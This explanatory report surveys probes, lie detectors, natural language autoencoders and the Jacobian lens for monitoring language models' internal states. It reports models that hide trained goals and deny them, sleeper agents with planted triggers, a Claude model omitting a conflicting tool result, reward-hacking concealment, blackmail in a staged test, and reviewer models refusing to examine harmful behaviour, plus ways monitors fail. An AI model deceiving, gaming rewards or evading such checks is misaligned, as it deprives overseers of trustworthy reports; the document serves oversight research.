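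The researchers also paired the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system accepts prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores, and sends only the rest to Flash. The error rate was lowest when about 8 percent of prompts went to Flash, and it was lower than either classifier's alone. At some settings, the pair had a lower error rate than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide, though, so the saving is better established than the improvement in accuracy.

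### Cheap monitors at Anthropic

Anthropic had a similar reason for using internal states. Screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traffic with a separate model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, raised computing costs by about 25 percent. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested cheaper ways to find requests about biological weapons. One was a probe that keeps a running score, averages it equally with each new token's score, and reports the highest value it reaches. Another method, retraining only the main model's last layer as a classifier, did about as well as a separate classifier that costs a quarter as much to run as the main model.

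They then used these monitors as the first of two stages. If a share f of harmless prompts goes on to the second stage, the cost is:

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

Suppose the probe uses 0.1 percent as much compute as the main model, and the second stage uses as much as the main model. If the probe passes 5 percent of prompts to the second stage, monitoring uses 5.1 percent as much compute as the main model. In tests, the probe reduced the monitoring system's compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. But nobody had yet attacked these monitors directly, and a prompt that fools the probe never reaches the second stage.

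Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a later version against people who were trying to break it. This system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. If the score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

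final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage, and the system's refusal rate was 0.05 percent, so about one escalation in 110 ended in a refusal. Anthropic could set the first threshold low because an exchange that crosses it only gets another check. The system needed 3.5 percent of the extra computation that the previous generation of classifiers needed. Over about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious weakness and no method that worked on all eight test questions.

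In the same study, probes that used fewer layers let more attacks through than a probe that used all of them, so a single intermediate layer was not the best place to look. The scores of the probe and the separate classifier agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, which helps explain why combining the probe and the classifier worked well.

None of these systems supplies a better answer. A misuse probe gives a high score to accurate instructions for making a weapon and a low one to a wrong date in a history essay. The Google and Anthropic systems show that a company can afford to check internal states on all its traffic, but they don't show whether a probe can detect that a model is saying something false.

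### Probes for a planted trigger

The first results on deception looked excellent. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when given a signal. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with hidden weaknesses if the year was 2024.

The researchers built the probe from only two training examples, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes." They subtracted the model's internal state for "yes" from its state for "no" and measured how far the states for new prompts pointed in the resulting direction. At a middle layer, this measure separated the prompts that would trigger bad code from the others with an AUC of 0.993, before the model had written anything. As expected, the same method found nothing in an ordinary Claude 2.

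But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Triggering and harmless prompts differed so much in these models that many methods would have found the difference. Anthropic's researchers suggested that the training that planted the trigger may have caused this difference, and they left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show a similar one.

### From one kind of lie to another

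Researchers usually say that a model lies when it states something it believes to be false. A lie probe therefore looks for a conflict between the model's statement and its belief. When the model believes its own false statement, there is no conflict to detect.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a widely used lie probe in 2025. Its training data pairs the same statements with instructions to be honest or dishonest. The original paper reported that the probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive replies while flagging 1 percent of ordinary ones. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) identified an error in the code that set the threshold, and the corrected detection rate is 73.2 percent.

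Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute then compared four detectors on two kinds of lie. For the first, they used prompts that told or pressured models to give wrong answers to trivia questions. For the second, they trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One model, trained to treat its user as a woman, used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French but, when asked, said it had no information about the user's gender. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies accepted, so 0.50 is chance.

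| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies | AUC on trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Final scores on unrelated yes/no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The fourth detector was another language model that read the first model's written reasoning. It scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in that reasoning.

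Part of the drop for Apollo's probe came from its threshold, which suited ordinary text but was wrong for these models. The probe's AUC was still 0.75. An operator could correct the threshold with labelled lies from the same model, but would not have any if the hidden behaviour were unknown.

On Liars' Bench, a collection of several kinds of lie, some probes fail in ways that a new cut-off cannot fix. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on other data and tested them on four parts of Liars' Bench, using the 24-billion-parameter model Mistral Small 3.1. For each part, they also trained a probe on one half and tested it on the other. The table gives AUC.

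| Kind of lie | Transferred probe, one fifth of the way up | Transferred probe, two thirds of the way up | Probe trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to questions with a harmful purpose | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

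An AUC of 0.13 means that the probe usually rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Reversing its scores would improve detection of that kind of lie but ruin detection of the model's false claims about itself, and an operator does not know in advance which kind the model will tell. No single layer worked well for every kind of lie. Reading from a later layer improved detection of two kinds but made it much worse for a third.

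The high scores in the last column show that the internal states contained a usable difference in every case, though not necessarily dishonesty itself.

### What a lie probe may be detecting instead

A model playing a flat-earther will say that the Earth is flat. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) used 15 such characters to test earlier lie probes. It counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, since a user sees the same falsehood whether or not the model is playing a character.

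On Llama 3.3 70B, most probes did well at first, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer came after a prompt that set up a character, and every true one came after an ordinary prompt, so a probe could score well by detecting the type of prompt. When the researchers put both answers after the same character prompt, the AUC of Apollo's probe fell from 0.86 to 0.44, and that of the "did you lie?" probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

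Another test separated truthfulness from instruction-following. The model was asked to add 7 and 6 and give its answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the false one, "[11]", followed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.40, and the exception had ranked the role-play lies backwards. Most of the probes apparently scored instruction-following as honesty. This could also explain part of the reversal on Liars' Bench, because a model that denies dangerous knowledge is doing what its safety training rewards.

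The researchers trained a new probe on simple facts and added questions that came with an instruction to answer wrongly. They labelled both possible answers by truth alone, so following instructions no longer predicted the label. This probe scored 0.98 in both versions of the role-play test. However, passing a few tests doesn't guarantee that a probe will pass others. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of the researchers' tests for misleading cues but scored 0.17 on the role-play test with a shared prompt.

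*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work by Kumar in which a change of writing style reduced the performance of probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance, and training on more varied styles restored nearly perfect detection.

### More data and a simple baseline

The best recent results come from much larger and more varied training sets. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, half of them containing a known falsehood. Most of these falsehoods can be recognized from the conversation itself, for example when an assistant misreports the result of a tool it just used. Their probes combine states from six layers, spread from 30 to 90 percent of the way through the network.

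The researchers tested the probes on AI agents given an ordinary task and secret instructions to do something harmful. After each step, the system added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The best probe separated harmful steps from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best language model that saw only the agent's actions. The gap was larger at a strict cut-off that allowed 1 percent false alarms, where one probe's detection rate on the largest Qwen model tested was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than the language model's. The researchers chose these cut-offs using the test data, so an operator who must choose one in advance may do worse.

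The probes also worked on some lies that nobody could detect from the text, as when two models both deny having a certain goal and only one is lying. Across eight models trained to hide a goal, AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five, about 0.82 for two and 0.63 for one. These results are much better than those of Cooney and colleagues on similar models. Part of the difference may be that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested only lies that showed in the model's written reasoning.

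A much simpler method did just as well on the hidden goals as the researchers' main probe. They asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared its final scores for the two possible replies. The median AUC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe. Anthropic got similar results in tests on models that say things they believe to be false. According to *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, asking a model separately whether its own reply was a lie gave AUCs of 0.82 to 0.88.

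A probe can also fail when auditors test the model in the wrong situation. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to recommend a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers and to deny doing so. When the prompt described the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94 percent of the false denials, with 2 percent false alarms. When the prompt described the user as being on the free plan, the probe caught 2 percent, so an audit that used only free accounts would have missed nearly all of them. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal of promoting Bird Labs when it is serving free users.

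### What a flag is worth

Distorted answers are probably rare in a good system, so even an accurate probe may flag mostly correct answers. Suppose a model gives a million answers, of which 1,000 are distorted, and a probe catches 95 percent of the distorted answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the correct ones. It would flag 950 distorted answers and 9,990 correct ones, so only about 9 percent of the flagged answers would be distorted.

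| | Distorted | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are right, or 8.7 percent. For any probe, the share is:

share of flags that are right = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × e)

Here b is the share of answers that are distorted, c is the share of distorted answers that the probe catches, and e is the share of correct answers that it flags. If one answer in ten were distorted, 91 percent of the same probe's flags would be correct. A test set in which half the answers are lies therefore makes a probe look far more trustworthy than it will be in use.

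Automatically replacing flagged answers could add many errors here. If these were yes/no questions and the system reversed every flagged answer, it would correct 950 answers but make 9,990 correct ones wrong, raising the number of wrong answers from 1,000 to 10,040. With open questions, the system could take a new answer from a readout. If that answer were right 80 percent of the time, for distorted and correct answers alike, the system would correct 760 answers and make 1,998 wrong. The readout would have to be right more than 91.3 percent of the time to reduce the number of wrong answers.

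The flag is still very useful for choosing which answers to check again. A flagged answer has an 8.7 percent chance of being distorted, compared with 0.1 percent for a random answer. By checking about 1 percent of the traffic, the operator can reach 95 percent of the distorted answers. If a second check catches 90 percent of the distorted answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the correct ones, about 955 flags remain, of which 855 (90 percent) are right. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which may well not hold if both detectors were trained on the same examples.

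Lowering the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would also help, because nearly half the first-stage flags would then be correct. AUC is a poor measure of performance at such low rates, so Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used a version that covers only false-alarm rates between 0.1 and 10 percent and gives more weight to the low end.

### What the system can do next

Asking the model again without the suspect document or opinion is often the useful step that takes the least computing. In the example this means 10,940 extra runs, or about 1 percent more computing if the answers are of similar length. If the answer stays the same, the context probably did not cause the problem, although the answer may still be wrong. If it changes, the context affected the answer but may have been right.

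Answers also change at random. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected lies by asking models the same question with and without pressure. When a stronger model reviewed the cases, about a quarter of the labels changed. In the tests for sycophancy, many of the apparent lies were probably random variation. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided this in one of their tests by using only questions that a model had answered the same way all ten times. A deployed system could check flagged answers for consistency in the same way, but running each one ten times would add about 11 percent to computing costs.

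Another option is to have a second model review the answer. Hopkins and colleagues found that models were better at judging whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than at answering "did you lie?" about the same text. The largest Qwen model they tested reached an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts, while small models were near chance. Training a detector specifically for the task raised its AUC from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie it had seen in training, but it reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones.

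A reviewer can share the first model's errors, especially if both had similar training. For example, if both models come from Chinese developers, they may repeat the same official account of a political event, leaving it uncorrected. A reviewer can also raise false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14 percent of the harmless cybersecurity questions that Kramár and colleagues had chosen to resemble attacks. Some reviewers may not complete the review at all. In tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, some commercial models blocked many of the requests to examine harmful behaviour.

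Warning the user takes almost no effort and leaves the answer in place. But if the system warned users after every first-stage flag, more than ten in eleven warnings would appear on correct answers, and users would probably learn to ignore them. It makes more sense to warn after a second check and to name the doubtful claim so the user can look it up.

Withholding an answer is reasonable when showing it could do serious harm, which is why misuse systems do it. For ordinary questions, withholding the answer after a single flag is a poor response, because 9,990 people would lose a correct answer to protect 950 from a distorted one. The balance is different for a question about a medical dose, where the system could withhold only the dose figure.

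Human review is the most expensive choice. At three minutes each, the 10,940 flags would take 547 hours to review, while the 955 left after a second check would take about 48. Reviewers need the right expertise and sources, and they may have to read private conversations. They are also too slow for most live chats, so human review mainly suits decisions that can wait, such as those on insurance claims. Reviewers who see only flagged answers can't tell how many distorted ones the probe missed. To estimate that number, the operator must also send them a large random sample of unflagged answers, because only about one in 20,000 of these is distorted in the example.

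## Can internal states be translated into text that an auditor can trust?

A probe gives an auditor a score but no explanation, and it detects only what someone trained it to detect. In 2026 Anthropic published two methods that turn internal states into words. Natural language autoencoders produce a few paragraphs describing a state, and the Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of words. Auditors don't have to decide in advance what to look for, so they can find problems that nobody has built a probe for. However, some of the text is false, and auditors can't tell which parts from the wording alone.

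### Describing a state and rebuilding it

Nobody knows the correct description of an internal state, so researchers can't train a model on examples of good descriptions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead counted a description as good if another model could rebuild the state from it.

Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) involves three copies of one language model. The target is the model under study, and its states all come from a single layer. The verbaliser takes one of these states in place of a token in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor gets only the description and turns it back into a vector. Training makes the rebuilding error as small as possible:

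error = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

h is the target's internal state, V(h) is the verbaliser's description of it, and R is the reconstructor. The squared bars mean the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors' entries. In each round of training, the verbaliser describes a batch of states and the reconstructor tries to rebuild them from the descriptions. The researchers then adjust the reconstructor to reduce its errors, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser favour descriptions that led to small errors.

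An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because a state from deep in the network is very different from the token vectors it normally receives. The researchers therefore first trained the verbaliser and the reconstructor on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read passages of text and wrote down what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learned to produce the summaries from the states, and the reconstructor learned to produce the states from the summaries. This training gave the descriptions their style, and the researchers acknowledge that it also introduced biases they did not study carefully.

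They report success as the share of variance recovered:

share recovered = 1 − error / average of ‖h − average h‖²

A reconstructor that always guessed the average state would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The summaries alone scored 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions then capture most of the variation between states, but the missing 20 to 40 percent could include the detail an auditor needs.

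The training target doesn't reward descriptions for being true or in readable English, so the two models could have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse with the altered text, so most of the information was in the text's ordinary meaning.

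The researchers also tested whether the target model uses the information in a description of its internal state. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a man who grabs a carrot, and the description of its state at the end of the first line repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt a state from both the original and the edited description, and added the difference between these two states to the model's own state. About half the time, the second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", as intended.

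### The tool that returned 492

One of their cases comes close to the problem of a final output that differs from what the model has worked out. Before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, its auditors noticed that the model sometimes ignored surprising tool results. In one test, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. It had been instructed that users could not see tool outputs, for security reasons, but also that it should report results accurately.

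The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and went back to it when writing its reply. They mentioned deception and an incorrect answer only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers therefore think the model registered the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive the user.

The descriptions alone could not establish this. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it might do the sum itself if a state contains the numbers in the question. The same doubt applied to the arithmetic probes that Sun and colleagues trained, and a verbaliser can calculate far more than a small probe.

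The researchers checked the explanation with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each of many simple patterns inside the network contributed to a particular output. A pattern for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool. A pattern for numbers ending in 92 was active at the tool's result. The model drew on both when it wrote the answer, but more strongly on the earlier one. This is good evidence about where 491 came from, but it isn't evidence about intent, because that part of the explanation relies on the earlier descriptions not mentioning deception, and descriptions leave things out.

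No rule for choosing between layers would have improved this reply, because the model's internal answer, its stated answer and the true answer were all 491. A probe for correct answers would have found no error. The reply was misleading because it omitted the tool's different result. A user who asks for a calculation by computer will take 491 to be the computer's result, and will go on trusting a faulty tool with problems too hard to check by hand. The model could have given both figures and explained which one it believed. If the tool had been right and the model's arithmetic wrong, the same preference for its own figure would have produced a wrong answer that seemed to come from the tool.

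An operator could have caught the omission without access to the model's internals by comparing the tool's log with the reply. The NLA helped explain the behaviour, which matters to a developer who wants to train it away.

The researchers used it in a similar way when early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language long before the model wrote anything in it, as if the user were really a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

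In another case, which the researchers call "answer thrashing", Opus 4.6 kept working out that an answer was 24 and then writing 48. The output was clearly distorted, but anyone could read the right answer in the model's written reasoning. The researchers suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers, and used the NLA to investigate.

### Which parts of a description to believe

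Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLA descriptions contain false claims about the model's input at a substantial rate, and that more training did not reduce this rate. In the carrot example, one description quoted a line about "wearing my white jacket" that appeared nowhere in the prompt. An auditor can catch such errors by checking the prompt, but can't use the prompt to check a claim about what the model was considering.

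To see which claims deserve more trust, the researchers ran the NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim against the passage. Haiku made some mistakes, so the results are approximate. Claims about a passage's general theme were true more often than claims about specific details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a royal chronicle that the passage did not mention.

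The training method helps explain this kind of error. The name of a related chronicle gives the reconstructor information about the subject, so it can reduce the rebuilding error even though it is false. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting true ones damaged the rebuilt state most, followed by false ones on a related subject, then irrelevant ones. The differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

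Repetition is a more practical guide. Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens were more likely to be true. But neighbouring states are similar, so the verbaliser could misread several of them in the same way. Agreement between their descriptions is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with a different method. The test also covered only claims about the text. It is unknown whether repetition is as good a guide to claims about the model's reasoning, because there are no known correct answers to check those against.

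How much an NLA reveals also depends on which layer it reads. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores replies during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Text from an NLA on a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned this motive, and sometimes named the fictional study from which the model had learned about the flaws. Text from an NLA two thirds of the way up correctly mentioned individual habits but not the motive behind them, so an auditor who had only that NLA would have missed the main point.

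In a test on this model, an AI auditor had to discover the hidden motive without seeing the training data. It succeeded only 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA, compared with less than 3 percent with other tools, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Anthropic calls the exercise a toy model of misalignment and advises investigators to corroborate NLA descriptions before fully trusting them.

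### False alarms, misses and cost

The researchers also used the NLA to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They couldn't observe the suspicion directly, but they knew which conversations were tests. They took descriptions of 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each conversation, and flagged the conversation if any description referred to a test.

They flagged 26 percent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and less than 1 percent of ordinary Claude.ai conversations. They also flagged 2 of 50 (4 percent) of Anthropic's internal coding sessions with Claude Code, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The descriptions had the subject right, but a reader could easily think the model was taking a test when it was only discussing one.

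With only 50 sessions, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 0.5 to 14 percent. The rate also depends on how many tokens an auditor reads. If each token had the same independent chance of causing a flag, reading 500 tokens per session instead of 50 would raise the rate from 4 percent to about a third. Tokens from one conversation are not independent, so the real increase would be smaller, but an operator who reads more states should still expect more false alarms.

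The method also missed suspicions that the model had put in writing. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the NLA found suspicion in fewer conversations than simply reading the replies did. One reason is that the NLA was applied to only 50 tokens of a reply several thousand tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it, so an auditor can't treat a description with nothing suspicious in it as evidence that nothing is wrong.

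Some information may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that may be unable to describe a trigger planted in it, even though other methods can detect the trigger. They are unsure whether an NLA would find it.

The computation required limits how widely the method can be used. Describing one state takes about 500 tokens, so describing the state at every token of a 1,000-token reply would take about half a million. The researchers consider it impractical to read every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

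An operator could use the NLA only on answers already flagged by a probe that needs little compute, but even this would take a lot of compute. In the earlier example of a million answers, the probe flagged 10,940. Describing 20 states from each would take about 109 million tokens. If the original answers averaged 500 tokens, that would be 22 percent of the total length of the million answers.

### Reading words with the Jacobian lens

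The Jacobian lens needs no second language model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers measured how a small change in an intermediate state affects the final layer's states, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over many positions in 1,000 pieces of text:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Here t is the position of the token whose state changes at layer l, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The result is a matrix that shows how much each entry of the final state changes, on average, for a small change in each entry of the earlier state. The lens applies this matrix and then the model's own last step:

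Jacobian lens = softmax(U · norm(J(l) · h(l)))

The words with the highest scores are those that the state makes more likely on average, now or later in the text. The logit lens uses the same formula without the matrix J. The tuned lens uses a matrix that predicts the final output, so it tends to skip ahead to the answer on questions that take several steps. The Jacobian lens is more likely to show the steps. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5.

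The lens works best in the middle layers. Its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few it shows only the next token.

A word could appear in the lens without affecting the answer, so the researchers tested for an effect by changing the state. They measured how strongly a state pointed in the directions for two words, such as "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two values and left the rest of the state unchanged. The table gives some of the results.

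| Task | Swap | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the legs of the animal that spins webs | spider to ant | 8 | 6 |
| Name the capital of France | France to China | Paris | Beijing |
| Name the continent of France | France to China | Europe | Asia |
| Name an author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish to French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish to French | Spanish text | Spanish text |

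On 50 two-step questions like the one about spiders, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new word 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in Haiku 4.5. In a broader test covering countries, months, animals and numbers, it worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Swaps of number words did poorly, perhaps because the model doesn't represent small numbers in the directions the lens reads. That makes the lens less promising for arithmetic errors.

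These experiments provide evidence that the model uses the information being read, which most probes lack. The researchers split the model's representation of a hidden step, such as "spider", into the part that the lens can express and the rest. The expressible part accounted for about 10 to 15 percent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28 percent of trials, and in 6 percent when the researchers stopped it from influencing the expressible part in later layers.

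### One word for several situations

A list of words has no grammar, so an auditor has to guess what each word refers to. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that "fake" appeared when Claude read search results written to manipulate it, when Sonnet 4.5 read a staged blackmail scenario, and, along with "secretly" and "fraud", in a model trained to sabotage code. An alarm triggered by "fake" would not distinguish a model that had noticed deception from a model that was engaging in it.

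Intervening on an internal state can sometimes narrow down what it means. When the researchers suppressed "fake", "fictional" and similar words in the blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5 threatened blackmail in some runs, which it had never done before. Its earlier good behaviour apparently depended partly on recognising that the scenario was staged. An auditor who read only the replies would have had no reason to doubt the original result.

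The lens is also limited to concepts that fit in one token. A name or explanation that takes several words may show up only in fragments.

### What practised behaviour leaves out

A more serious limitation, shown in the last row of the table, is that Opus and Sonnet do much of their routine work without the representations that the lens reads. In the Spanish example, "Spanish" appeared in the lens while the model continued the passage, but replacing it made no difference.

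In other cases, the relevant information does not appear in the lens. The researchers gave a model text with lines of a fixed width and had it write more. The model broke its own lines at about the right place, which requires tracking the number of characters, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. When they asked the model for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed its answer. The researchers conclude that many automatic computations bypass the part of the model's internal states that the lens reads.

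They also deleted the strongest words in the lens throughout the text. Performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero, but the model still wrote fluently and was about as good as before at answering multiple-choice questions and finding facts in a passage. The swap between France and China shows that later layers can use the country in the lens, but the deletion suggests that the model often answers simple questions without it.

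A lens may therefore be least informative about the distorted answers a model gives most habitually. If training has made a model routinely agree with its users or repeat a standard false account, it could do so automatically and leave no trace in the lens output. The researchers did not test such cases. Until someone does, an auditor can treat a suspicious word in the lens output as a reason to investigate, but should not clear an answer just because the lens shows nothing unusual.

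### Outside checks and Anthropic's own view

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the models, and outsiders have no access to Claude's internal states. Anthropic did invite independent commentaries on the Jacobian lens. The most relevant for an auditor is from Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. Commentaries also came from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of human consciousness that inspired the work, and from four researchers who study whether AI systems could be conscious. Anthropic has also released code for both methods, so anyone can try them on open models.

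The original lens method gave every position in the text equal weight, even though some positions give very noisy measurements. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a revised version that groups similar states, computes a separate matrix for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In tests they present as preliminary, this version showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

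According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed for a complete account of how neural networks work, but has moved towards research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems that way, so monitors that read only the text may miss more. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal states directly. The team also investigates unwanted behaviour after the fact, including recent cybersecurity incidents, and its findings often depend on what the model was considering when it acted.

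## What would overseers gain and lose by relying on internal readouts?

Developers, operators, auditors and regulators have so far relied mostly on text to find out what a model is doing. Reasoning models write out their steps before answering, and this chain of thought often contains information that the final answer leaves out. Newer models depend less on a chain of thought, and internal readouts are one of the few possible substitutes.

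### Written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that monitoring the chain of thought was substantially more effective than monitoring actions and final outputs alone in almost every setting it studied. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had already warned that this source of evidence might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. More reassuringly, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found in March 2026 that models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning.

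Later results are less reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

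One of these properties is the need to write down intermediate steps. According to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when instructed to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this ability only with explicit instructions and gives no figures for ordinary use.

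Models are unlikely to become easier to monitor through their written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing out their steps when their initial training has made them better at predicting text. Some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI calls measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Developers want better text prediction for other reasons, so they can't easily avoid making models better at reasoning without writing.

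The main argument for internal readouts is that a probe or lens may detect steps that never appear in the text. A model that solves a problem silently still computes the solution in its internal states, and the Jacobian lens detected such steps for a short sum.

However, readouts don't become more reliable just because written reasoning becomes less reliable. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways in which current oversight could get worse. They call methods that examine internal states a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Simple probes are entering production, while more advanced tools remain experimental. Google and Anthropic run probes on live traffic, but according to the critical essay *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI did not use other techniques of this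 kind when it released Astra, although it was investing in alternatives.

Written reasoning also remains useful. AISI expects monitors to keep working where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. An operator can sometimes preserve this evidence by running a smaller model for longer. OpenAI's December 2025 study found that a smaller model run this way could match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, though it used more computation.

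Most of these studies are about misconduct by AI agents, not ordinary wrong answers. An operator can check a date against a source or redo a sum whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning. The decline of written reasoning therefore matters most where people can't check the answer themselves, which is also where it is hardest to show that a readout works.

### What the model knows, or what people would believe

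In 2021 the Alignment Research Center called this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). It described the core difficulty as mapping an AI's model of the world onto a human one.

In ARC's example, a camera films a diamond in a room. An AI predicts what will happen in the room, and researchers train a second system, the reporter, to answer questions by reading the AI's internal states. People who watch the camera footage provide the training answers. The table, based on ARC's *ELK prize results*, shows how two possible reporters answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

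| What happened | What the camera shows | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief hacked the camera and took the diamond | The diamond | Yes | No |

The direct translator reports what the AI's internal states represent, while the human simulator works out what a person watching the camera would believe. Both give the same answers when the person judges correctly, so a high score on those cases doesn't show which one the researchers have trained.

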